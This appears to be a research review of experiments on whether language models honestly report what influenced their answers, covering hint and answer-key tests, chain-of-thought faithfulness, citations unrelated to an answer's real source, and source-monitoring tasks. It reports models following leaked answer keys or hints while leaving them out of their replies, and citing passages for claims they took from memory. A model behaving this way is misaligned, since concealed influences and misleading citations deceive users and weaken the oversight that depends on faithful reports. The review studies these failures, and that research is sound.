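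Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports became uninformative when the note was presented as context instead of as an answer key for grading. When the system prompt said "Context: the answer to the user's question is X", the model credited the note in 100% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 96% of the cases where it didn't, so its score fell from 0.96 to 0.52. A model arguably shouldn't use an answer key marked for grading, and that may prompt it to say when it did, whereas a note offered as context carries no such warning. Because the questions were of the same kind, the 0.96 can't reflect a general ability to tell what influenced its answers.

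Other results from the answer-key test rest on too few cases to interpret. GPT-5 credited none of its eight influential keys, but a model that credits a fifth of such keys would still credit none of eight about one time in six. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only six influential keys. GPT-5 mini had 14 and credited none of them. The neutral note influenced the models more often, and six of the eight models credited it in 29% to 96% of the cases where it made no difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.42, worse than chance, because it credited the note more often when it hadn't mattered than when it had.

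The instruction could have confused the models here, since it lists information from the user, documents or passages but not system prompts. When the researchers added system prompts to the list, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.68.

Real prompts often contain conflicting sources. Zhou and colleagues paired a correct answer from one source with a wrong answer from another, and required the report to name the right source. The three open models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. On the pieces whose answer the model gave, they scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so their reports barely separated necessary from unnecessary information.

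Asking a model whether it knows an answer sometimes reveals more about a suggestion's influence than asking what its answer relied on. The researchers asked the original Qwen3-8B, without letting it reason first, whether it knew the answer to a question, and treated a low probability of "yes" as a sign that a suggestion would influence it. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, this predicted influence with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.73, depending on the question set, while the model's source reports scored 0.49 to 0.52. The comparison is tilted in favor of the yes-or-no question, because the researchers chose the best cut-off after seeing the results, and the answers being predicted came from a version of the model they had trained. Even so, Qwen3-8B seems to have had some relevant information about what it knew that it didn't use in its source reports.

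### Reports that leave no room for inference

The low scores are compatible with the results of Afendulev and colleagues, who obtained 92–100% of the expected answers and reports on simple facts. A model can get those reports right by checking whether the document states an answer, but it can't tell from the prompt whether it would have answered differently without the document.

Neither test lets a model say that it inferred the answer. In the earlier example of the hotel and the Eiffel Tower, Zhou and colleagues' instruction requires the model to name the document, while Afendulev and colleagues make it choose between "context" and "knowledge", though it used both. Ranjan and colleagues distinguish words a model was given from words it produced, which also leaves no label for inference. A model's accuracy on these tests is therefore weak evidence of whether it could report a mixed origin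 correctly.

Models can also be asked to identify the passage of a long text that an answer relied on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which models return the text behind an answer and researchers check whether that text alone reproduces the answer. It did so in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, all older models. A model might have given the same answer without the passage, so even a perfect score would show only that the passage was sufficient.

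### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

The commercial models' reasoning is hidden, so the tests above can't show whether it mentioned the suggestion. Many open models write out their full reasoning before answering, and researchers have used them to look for influences that a model mentions in its reasoning but leaves out of its reply.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to twelve open models and 498 exam and science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model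 switched to that option.

Five of the hints were text claiming that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, that a Stanford professor favoured it, that metadata listed it as the answer, that an automatic grader expected it, or that someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission. The remaining hint moved the option to first place and influenced only 186 answers, compared with 10,276 for the text hints.

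Young measured acknowledgement in two main ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and, if it found none, passed the reasoning to a panel of three other models. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up paper and shows how often words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

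| Hint | Acknowledged in reasoning (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged in reasoning (phrases, then panel) | Hint words in reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| Automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| Leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

The professor's opinion was the most acknowledged hint according to a search for phrases, but one of the least acknowledged according to a judge looking for dependence. Reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, which the search counts as acknowledgement and the judge may not. Any single acknowledgement rate should therefore be reported with its definition. The difference in definitions also complicates comparison with the 2025 experiment. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of influential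 hints in Young's test, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser standard could each have contributed.

Acknowledgement rates varied just as much between models. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, they ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer in essentially the same responses. Hint words often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and the reverse was rare. Among 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 55.4% had hint words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither and 0.5% only in the answer.

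In one of Young's examples, the model Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer to an anatomy question was A, noted that the answer key listed C, and chose C. Its whole reply was "C". In a more misleading example, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about diabetic patients with catheters and found medical support for option B, but followed the hint to option D. Its reply justified D with an account of diluted urine and mineral deposits that appeared nowhere in its reasoning, so a reader would think the answer came from medical knowledge.

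The figure of 55.4% is weaker evidence of concealment than these examples suggest. The prompts told the models to select exactly one option, and in most of the cases from the models with the widest gaps, the reply was just a letter. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used no hint words in any of its 819 influenced answers, but a reply of "B" can't include a source. When models did explain their answers, they sometimes disclosed a lot. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B, for example, repeated in their answers most of the hints they had mentioned in their reasoning.

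The word search can also find acknowledgements that aren't there, although Young calls it conservative because it misses paraphrases. Its words for the earlier-answer hint include "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about something else. For 72.2% of the answers influenced by that hint, the search found an acknowledgement in the reasoning only. Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge, found one in the reasoning of just 35.5%, so it didn't recognise at least half of the supposedly dropped acknowledgements for this hint.

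Asking a model directly what it relied on seems to move the omission from the final answer to the reasoning. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, open models often drafted the "RELIED ON" line in their reasoning. Before any training, the final line contradicted the draft in only 2% of those cases. When these models wrongly answered "none", they had usually settled on it while reasoning.

### Hints that the model didn't need

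The hint experiments measure how often a model acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They exclude answers the model would have given without the hint. A model that mentions every hint it sees would therefore get a perfect score, even though its acknowledgements would not show whether a hint had influenced its answer.

The results for users who claim expertise suggest that this is a real problem. Qwen3-14B credited every influential claim from a supposed professor, but it also credited 57% of the claims that made no difference. The first result alone would look flawless in a hint experiment. Young used a similar professor hint, and 58.8% of the answers it influenced mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the reply. Without knowing how often uninfluenced answers also mentioned the professor, we can't tell how much those mentions depended on the hint's influence.

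Hint experiments also tend to use wrong hints, which, like wrong suggestions, are the easiest for models to report accurately. Models may fail to mention correct hints far more often. Young cites work by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The commercial models also reported wrong suggestions more accurately than correct ones, but by a much smaller margin.

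### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. A short text can't describe all of that computation, so an account that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

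Researchers tested three small open models with hints from a professor, from metadata and from black squares marking the favoured option. In at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint, the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with three dots to test whether it had affected the answer. The answer changed in over 20% of the unacknowledged cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

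A further test separated the effect of the hint from the effect of the reasoning it produced. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the reasoning written without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it but not mentioning it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$
\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\bigr], \qquad
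\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\bigr]
$$

The indirect effect is how much the reasoning produced by a hint changes the probability of the hinted answer once the hint itself is removed. If the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect would be 0.30. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model on every set of questions. So the reasoning helped produce the answer and wasn't merely an excuse written after the decision.

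This is good evidence that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove its reasoning had no effect on the answer. It doesn't show that the reasoning accurately reports where the answer came from. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option D, and the argument then makes the model more likely to choose D. The argument is part of the cause, but it would also persuade a reader that the model reached D from its own knowledge. Zaman and Srivastava accept part of this point. They consider hint experiments useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence, but object to using them to measure faithfulness in general.

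Their argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. They generated up to 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses acknowledged the hint. For the professor's hint, Google's Gemma model with four billion parameters came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that single responses are incomplete. But if a model acknowledges the hint at random with probability $p$, the chance is

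$$
1 - (1 - p)^k
$$

If each response independently acknowledges the hint with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses does so rises with $k$ whenever $p$ is between zero and one. A $p$ of only 0.13 gives a chance of about 0.9 at 16 responses. It is more informative that extra samples barely raised the rate for metadata and black-square hints in the small models, which suggests that those models hardly ever acknowledge such hints. In any case, a user normally sees one response.

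There is also some doubt about which responses belonged in the analysis. The model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against human annotations, so it missed most of the real acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the three-dots test, and a related test that removes single reasoning steps from the model's weights, on responses that contained none of the hint's words.

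When nobody has asked for sources, an answer that leaves them out can reasonably be called incomplete rather than wrong. That description fits Young's one-letter replies well, but not the closing lines that Zhou and colleagues asked for, where a model could name the user as a source. If a model adopts a user's answer that it wouldn't otherwise have given and writes "none" in that line, it has answered a direct question wrongly.

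## Citations that name a document the answer did not come from

Many people get source reports from a model without asking for them, in the form of citations. A retrieval system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. The model then writes an answer with bracketed numbers that point to the passages. A reader who sees "[2]" after a date will usually assume the model got the date from passage 2.

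Whether a model took its answer from memory or from the passage it cites matters a good deal when the two differ. Suppose a hospital changes a dosage guideline after a model's training has ended. A model that answers from memory will give the old dose and may cite the new guideline for it. Before the change, the model could have answered from memory in the same way, and a reader who checked the citation would have found the dose there.

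### How often a cited claim comes from memory

Abbas and colleagues measured this behavior with the substitution method described earlier, in which a model answers from passages with an altered number. Six open models each answered 800 factual questions from the ASQA collection. The table leaves out answers that the method couldn't classify.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
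|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, although the 3B and 7B models hardly differed. A likely reason is that larger models have memorized more. Of the 35 memory claims from Qwen2.5-7B, 29 involved a number that the model could also produce without any passages. Size isn't the only factor, since the Llama model answered from memory at almost twice the rate of the similarly sized Qwen model.

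Like the 7B model's rate, the 14B model's rate fell, from 13.3% to 8.5%, when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years. They also tried two other question sets with Qwen2.5-7B, but found only four memory claims in one and three in the other, too few for a comparison.

The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. The other four cited a passage for 89–100% of their memory claims, about as often as for claims that came from the passages. We can score these citations the same way as the "RELIED ON" lines in the previous section. When we pool the four models and exclude answers that objected to the source, 95% of passage claims have a citation and 6% of memory claims don't. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.51, so knowing whether a number has a citation is almost no help in telling where it came from.

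The four models could cite well enough when they took a claim from the passages. The passage they cited for such claims contained the number in 86% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the model.

The title *Cited but Unused* somewhat overstates what the experiment establishes. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, after changing the film's date in the passages to 1952. The model answered Jerry Reed, gave the film's real date of 1977, and cited three passages. The date came from memory, but the actor's name, which was the requested answer, may have come from the passages. The researchers acknowledge that their label applies only to the altered value. Since they count a claim as cited if its sentence has any citation, some of these citations may be accurate for the rest of the sentence.

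### Why checking for support doesn't find these claims

The usual automatic check on a citation uses a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to score how well the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low scores identify the claims that came from memory. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen claim from memory scores lower than a randomly chosen one from a passage, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

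Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models, even though they used the passage that best supported each claim. Adding three more checkers gave an average of 0.53 over all 24 measurements. Checking only the cited passages for Qwen2.5-7B also gave 0.53.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by the way a model chooses its citation. Suppose the passages are accurate and the model remembers that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977. It writes 1977 from memory, then cites a passage that gives the same date. The checker gives a high score because the two agree. If the model had read the date in that passage instead, it could have written the same sentence with the same citation, and the checker would have returned the same score. A better checker wouldn't help, because the text is the same in both cases.

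That argument holds for accurate passages, but the experiment tested altered ones. The model's sentence gave 1977 while the passages gave 1952, so a good checker should have found the date unsupported. For Qwen2.5-7B, the claim's number appeared in the cited passages for none of the 35 memory claims, but for 96.5% of the cited passage claims. Searching the cited passages for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the checker gave the memory claims slightly higher support scores on average, 0.33 against 0.21.

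The figures from Abbas and colleagues suggest that these checkers were weak, although the researchers deny that this is to blame. The checkers seem to have matched the shared subject and missed the wrong date. A better checker could avoid this mistake and catch the outdated dose in the hospital example, but it still couldn't identify the probably much more common remembered claims that agree with an accurate passage.

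Human judgment has the same limit. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to read all the retrieved passages and rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5, considering, for example, whether a more credible passage was available. An automatic version had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings of individual statements, while the support checks it was compared with reached at most 0.61. This approach better measures how useful a citation is to a reader. But the annotators saw only the finished text and the passages, so a well-chosen citation could still receive the top rating when the model had remembered the claim from training.

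### Choosing a citation after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalisation" for when a model chooses an answer without regard to the documents and then looks for a document that fits it. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues took their distinction between correct and faithful citations from this paper.

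Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from training and the model picked that document because it matched, the citation is correct but post-rationalised, which the reader can't see. A model that matches words superficially might also cite the document about nightlife, a post-rationalised citation that the reader can see is wrong.

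Some systems write an answer without citations and then search for passages to attach to it. Such a citation can help a reader verify a statement, but it can't show where the statement came from. When a model writes citations along with its answer, experiments are needed to determine whether they identify the answer's source.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited in one answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a different document without explanation. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited this document for the same phrase.

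| Document with the pasted phrase | Cited for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |

The figures cover only cases where the new answer repeated the phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time.

The result for random documents is the easiest to interpret, because the pasted words were probably the only reason to cite them. The other documents were already on topic, so the model might have cited some of them without the pasted phrase. Wallat and colleagues don't report a control run to check this. The figure in their abstract, up to 57% of citations unfaithful, is the share of planted documents that the model cited in a test built to provoke the error, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

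The planted phrase also can't show that the answer came from memory. Command R+ might have read about the emperor penguin in a genuine source and then cited the planted document as well. Comparing the two experiments, Abbas and colleagues point out that planting a phrase detects a citation attached without support, while altering a value detects an answer produced without the passages. Wallat and colleagues caution that the extra text might change how the model arrives at its answer.

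Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the process that determines whether it adds a citation. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the Llama model in the table above. In one example, they asked for the capital of Uganda, and the prompt contained either the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or a sentence with a similar structure about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

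The researchers then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If the change makes a citation more likely, that part of the state affects the decision to cite. Let $D$ be how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. The effect of a patch is

$$
\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}
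$$

If $D$ were 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score would be 0.5, because the patch would have restored half of the difference in $D$ between the two documents.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential location. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the state at that word from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation. That state seems to record that the same name appeared in the document. The state at the answer word, "Kampala", wasn't among the strongest influences, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be if the model cites a document because it got the answer there. They conclude that the citation may depend on a shortcut, such as matching names, that runs in parallel with producing the answer.

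They could also change the citations while leaving the answers mostly intact. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a minor loss of correctness. The effect was much smaller on questions that required several documents, where the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

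This is good evidence that deciding to cite and producing the answer are partly separable in this model. The evidence for name matching is weaker, because every relevant document named the subject of the question and every irrelevant one was about something else. A model that checked whether the document answered the question would also need to notice the name. A document saying that Uganda borders Kenya would help distinguish the two explanations, since it matches the name without giving the capital. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so they couldn't directly test how much citing and answering overlap.

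### When the model objects to its source

In the 140 cases mentioned earlier, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and objected to the source, which is more useful than following the altered passages or silently ignoring them. For instance, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered date of December 20, 2029, with two citations, then warned that the dates seemed unusually high and that the supplied information could be mistaken.

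An answer that includes both values and the objection is the most informative kind of source report in these experiments. An ordinary citation gives one value and a place to look for it, while a label such as "context" or "knowledge" gives only a type of source. When an answer shows what the document states, what the model remembers and that the two conflict, the reader can look into the disagreement without having to trust the model's account of which source it used. In the hospital example, a pharmacist would see both doses and know to check which one was current.

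Other models almost never did this. Llama-3.1-8B did it five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the three smaller Qwen models never. Abbas and colleagues identified objections with a list of phrases they wrote after reading the 14B model's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models worded differently. But the difference doesn't depend entirely on the list. Among answers the substitution rule couldn't classify, 58% of the 14B model's contained both values, compared with 16% of the 7B model's.

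The 14B model reacted to small changes in dates, not only to absurd dates. It objected in 43 cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 193 when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Dates changed to 2029, the latest year the procedure allowed, made up 20% of the objections and 15.8% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

All these counts come from altered passages, so they don't show how often the model objects to accurate ones. If false alarms were frequent, readers would soon learn to ignore the warning. The behaviour also can't help when the passage agrees with the model's memory, because the model then has no reason to object.

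### Marking a claim as the model's own knowledge

A system could instead let the model explicitly mark a claim as coming from memory. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a format for this in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. A statement can cite either an excerpt from a retrieved document or a short text that the model writes from its own knowledge, along with a confidence score. If a question about an Olivia Rodrigo album mentions two songs and the documents help with only one, the model can supply the missing fact and mark it as remembered.

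Shen and colleagues evaluate these references partly by checking whether each one implies the statement that cites it. To test whether the confidence scores are realistic, they group the remembered references by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is factually correct. If a group's average confidence is 80% and 70% of its references are correct, the gap is ten percentage points. The overall error is the average gap, weighted by group size. After special training, Llama-3.1-8B had an error of about 0.1.

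Neither measure tests whether a claim marked as remembered came from memory. A model could take a fact from a document, present it with high confidence as its own knowledge, and score well on both.

Shen and colleagues found signs that models take answers from the documents but mark them as their own knowledge, which the researchers call plagiarism. They selected questions that the documents answered but the model had failed to answer without them. If a reference marked as the model's own knowledge still implied the answer, the model had probably taken it from the documents. The table shows the average share of such references.

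| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding references after writing the answer | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| Prompting with two examples | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Special training | 5.4% | 10.5% |

Some of these references may be genuine memories, since a model can fail to recall a fact in one test and produce it in another. The researchers don't penalise plagiarism in their main scores, because a well-rewritten passage may be more helpful to the user.

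Shen and colleagues withheld documents to sort the questions, but didn't change or remove a document to test where a particular claim came from. They also looked only for claims taken from a document but marked as remembered. They didn't look for the opposite error, which Abbas and colleagues found, where a remembered claim carries a citation to a document. That error could easily occur here, because the 8B model tended to cite documents both on questions it could answer reliably without them and on those it couldn't answer without them at all.

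The training examples may encourage that error. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o write them and told it to use the documents first, and remembered knowledge only when the documents were insufficient. A model trained on such examples can learn to mark a claim as remembered when the documents don't contain it, without learning anything about how it arrived at the claim.

Xu and colleagues define remembered claims similarly. Their annotators attributed a statement to the model's own knowledge only if they couldn't find it in, or reasonably infer it from, the question, the passages or the rest of the response. They put 3.1% of the statements in 1,200 responses from four models in this category, including some linking phrases with no factual content. They didn't rate the citations for these statements because no passage could support the statements.

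When the passages support only part of a sentence, annotators can add the number 0 as a citation for the remembered part. In one example, a passage supports the claim that a network hub repeats everything it receives, but no passage supports the rest of the sentence, which says that a switch can direct traffic. Citing only the passage could lead a reader to trust both halves. Annotators use the 0 for evaluation, but the models had no permitted way to mark a remembered fact, because they were instructed to use only the passages and to cite at least one for every sentence containing a factual claim. Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems could use a tag such as [P], for parametric knowledge, but they didn't test one.

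They also didn't manipulate the context to check the annotators' attributions. The annotators' agreement score was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement, but they were judging whether a fact appeared in the text, which is much easier than judging where the model got it. If a model remembered that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977 and a passage gave the same date, the annotators would attribute the date to the passage. The 3.1% figure therefore can't be compared with the rates from Abbas and colleagues, who studied only numbers that did appear in the passages.

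## Telling supplied information from what the model generated or inferred

In a long conversation, much of the text in the context is the model's own. If a model gives a wrong delivery date and later attributes it to the user, it will treat its own mistake as fact. In a preprint from July 2026, Ranjan and colleagues tested for this confusion with a task that psychologists give to people. The model works through pairs of words. In some pairs, both words are given and the model copies the second. In others, the second is blank and the model fills it in. The model then labels the second word "external" if the task supplied it or "internal" if the model produced it.

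The six open models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not carry over to current models.

### One trial in three formats

In the simplest format, the prompt might show "bread" with either "butter" or a blank beside it. The model replies once, giving the second word, a rating from 0 to 100 for how related the words are, the source of the second word, and its confidence in that source judgment from 1 to 6. Each pair starts a new conversation.

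Another format spreads the same four requests over four turns. The model writes "butter" in one turn, rates the pair in the next, then names the source, and finally gives its confidence.

The delayed format is closest to a memory test. The model goes through a list of 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with blanks, and gives only the second word and the rating for each. Afterward, the researchers show the model "bread" alone and ask where its paired word came from. The model has to find the pair earlier in the conversation and check whether the second word was given or left blank.

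### Judgments made straight away

When models were asked about the source within the same trial, every model correctly identified all the words it had made up. But the blank was still visible, which made this easier. Most models also tended to answer "internal", which raises the score on self-generated words even if a model can't tell the sources apart.

Results for supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 identified 94% of them in the single reply and 100% over four turns, while the standard Gemma model with 12 billion parameters identified 48% over four turns. Miscopying, where the model wrote a different word from the one supplied, was the strongest predictor of an error. The researchers estimate that most models were at least 95% accurate when they copied the word correctly.

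The errors after miscopying may not be errors. If the task supplies "butter" and the model writes "jam", "internal" correctly describes where "jam" came from, but the researchers score it as wrong. They acknowledge that the question makes little sense in such cases.

The smaller Gemma model also made source errors that miscopying doesn't explain. In the single reply, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words but named the correct source for all 53 words it copied correctly. Spreading the task over four turns cut miscopying to 10%, but the model then named the correct source for only 54% of the 129 words it copied correctly. It attributed the other 60 to itself, even though they were in the prompt a few lines earlier.

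### Judgments made after the whole list

In the delayed format, the models did much worse on their own words than on supplied ones. The table averages over all six models and both list lengths. Its last column gives balanced accuracy, the measure used earlier for source reports, which here is the mean of the two rates.

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
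| No feedback | 76% | 38% | 0.57 |
| Feedback after each answer | 57% | 57% | 0.57 |

Ranjan and colleagues see the advantage for supplied words as consistent with the theory of source monitoring in people, in which memories of things perceived carry more sensory detail than memories of things imagined. A simpler explanation is that most models tended to answer "external" whatever the word. The researchers' own measure of discrimination supports this. Let $H$ be the share of self-generated words that a model calls internal and $F$ the share of supplied words that it calls internal. Then

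$$
d' = z(H) - z(F)
$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that calls 30% of both kinds internal gets 70% of the supplied words right, but its $d'$ is zero because its answers don't distinguish the two kinds. A model that calls 84% of its own words and 16% of the supplied ones internal has a $d'$ of about 2.

Without feedback, $d'$ was close to zero for most models. Llama 3.3 was the exception, at 2.01 with the shorter list and 1.62 with the longer one, and it probably accounts for much of the average's small margin over chance. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt did not clearly change accuracy, so the tendency to answer "external" doesn't seem to come from the order.

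Miscopying explains little of the models' mistakes about sources. Without feedback, they named the right source for 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had miscopied.

Feedback made the two averages equal but didn't improve balanced accuracy, and its effect varied by model. Llama 3.3 improved to a $d'$ of 2.28 on the shorter list, where the researchers' small-sample correction limits the score to about 2.8. The standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to −0.95 on the same list, which means it tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. Swapping all its answers would have put it well above chance, so its answers contained some information about the source, but the experiment doesn't show why they were reversed.

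The poor average is more surprising given the feedback the model received. While it was still working through the list, it got messages such as "Last trial was a perceived trial type", meaning that the task had supplied the word, and parallel messages for words it had made up. The conversation therefore contained a written label for each kind of word before the test began, and a model that reliably referred back to these labels could have answered nearly everything correctly. Feedback also raised the odds of miscopying almost fourfold.

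In the immediate formats, models were more confident when they were correct. In the delayed format, their confidence was no guide to which judgments were right, since average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence in that format was 0.06 points higher on right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. The most confident model overall was the version of Gemma mentioned earlier, which nearly always attributed its own words to the user when it got no feedback.

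Even Llama 3.3, which improved with feedback, gave misleading confidence ratings. On the shorter list, a randomly chosen correct judgment had only a 34% chance of having a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, while uninformative ratings would give 50%. This is partly because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without.

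### What the word task tests

People have to rely on memory in this task, but a model has the transcript. Unless the conversation exceeds the context window, the model could in principle look up every word and every blank, so a low score shows that it failed to use a record it had.

The record may not always have been complete. The researchers used the default context length of Ollama, the program that ran the models. If the longest conversations exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out before the test. This could account for some of the harm that longer lists and feedback seemed to do, since both lengthen a conversation.

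The task tests whether a model keeps track of who wrote each word. "Internal" means that the model produced the word during the conversation, and there is no option for recalling a fact learned in training. A model that fills the blank after "bread" with "butter" is drawing on its training, but the task doesn't measure that. It doesn't measure influence either. When the task supplies "butter" and instructs the model to copy it, the right answer is "external" even if the model would have chosen the same word. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still be unable to tell whether a user's suggestion had changed its answer.

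A model might also guess who supplied a word from the word itself. Some chat models can tell their own summaries from human ones more often than chance, partly from cues such as length. A single word has almost no style, but the models rated pairs they had completed themselves as 12.8 points more related, on average, than supplied pairs. A rule that attributed the most closely related pairs to the model would therefore have beaten chance without any record of who wrote the word. Recognising typical output is also different from knowing its origin, since a user can easily supply the word the model would have picked.

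Llama 4, the largest model Ranjan and colleagues tested, did no better than smaller ones on several measures. Llama 4 uses only part of its network for each piece of text, and they suggest that source judgments depend on how much of a model is active at once. This explanation is a guess, because the sample included only one model of that design.

### Answers that need a premise from each source

The word task doesn't cover answers that are partly supplied and partly remembered. The earlier example, in which a document dates a hotel to the year before the Eiffel Tower opened (1889), shows what a test of such answers would involve. The table is an illustration and doesn't report an experiment.

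| Change to the prompt | Answer if the model combined both premises | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1888 | Nothing about the source |
| Remove the sentence about the hotel | No date, or a guess | The answer depended on the document |
| Replace the Eiffel Tower with an invented tower | No date, or a guess | The answer depended on something the model knew about the Eiffel Tower |
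| Add a false statement that the tower opened in 1899 | 1898 | The tower's date enters the calculation |

If the model still answered 1888 without the sentence about the hotel, it probably knew the hotel's opening date already and needed no inference.

The remembered premise is harder to test because editing the prompt cannot remove the tower's date from the weights. Asking about an invented tower comes close to removing it, but also changes the question. Supplying a false date in the prompt shows how the model uses a date for the tower, but not where the original date came from. The model may also reject a false date that conflicts with its training.

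In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was combining two remembered facts rather than reciting a stored answer. The account doesn't cover whether the model could have reported the intermediate step correctly.

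No study appears to score a model's reports of whether an answer came from training, the prompt or inference. Abbas and colleagues separate only memory from context, and even that is difficult without altering the passages. They compared ten methods of detecting which claims came from memory. The best contrasted the model's predictions with and without the context, but they conclude that it measures what the model knew, which may differ from what it used.

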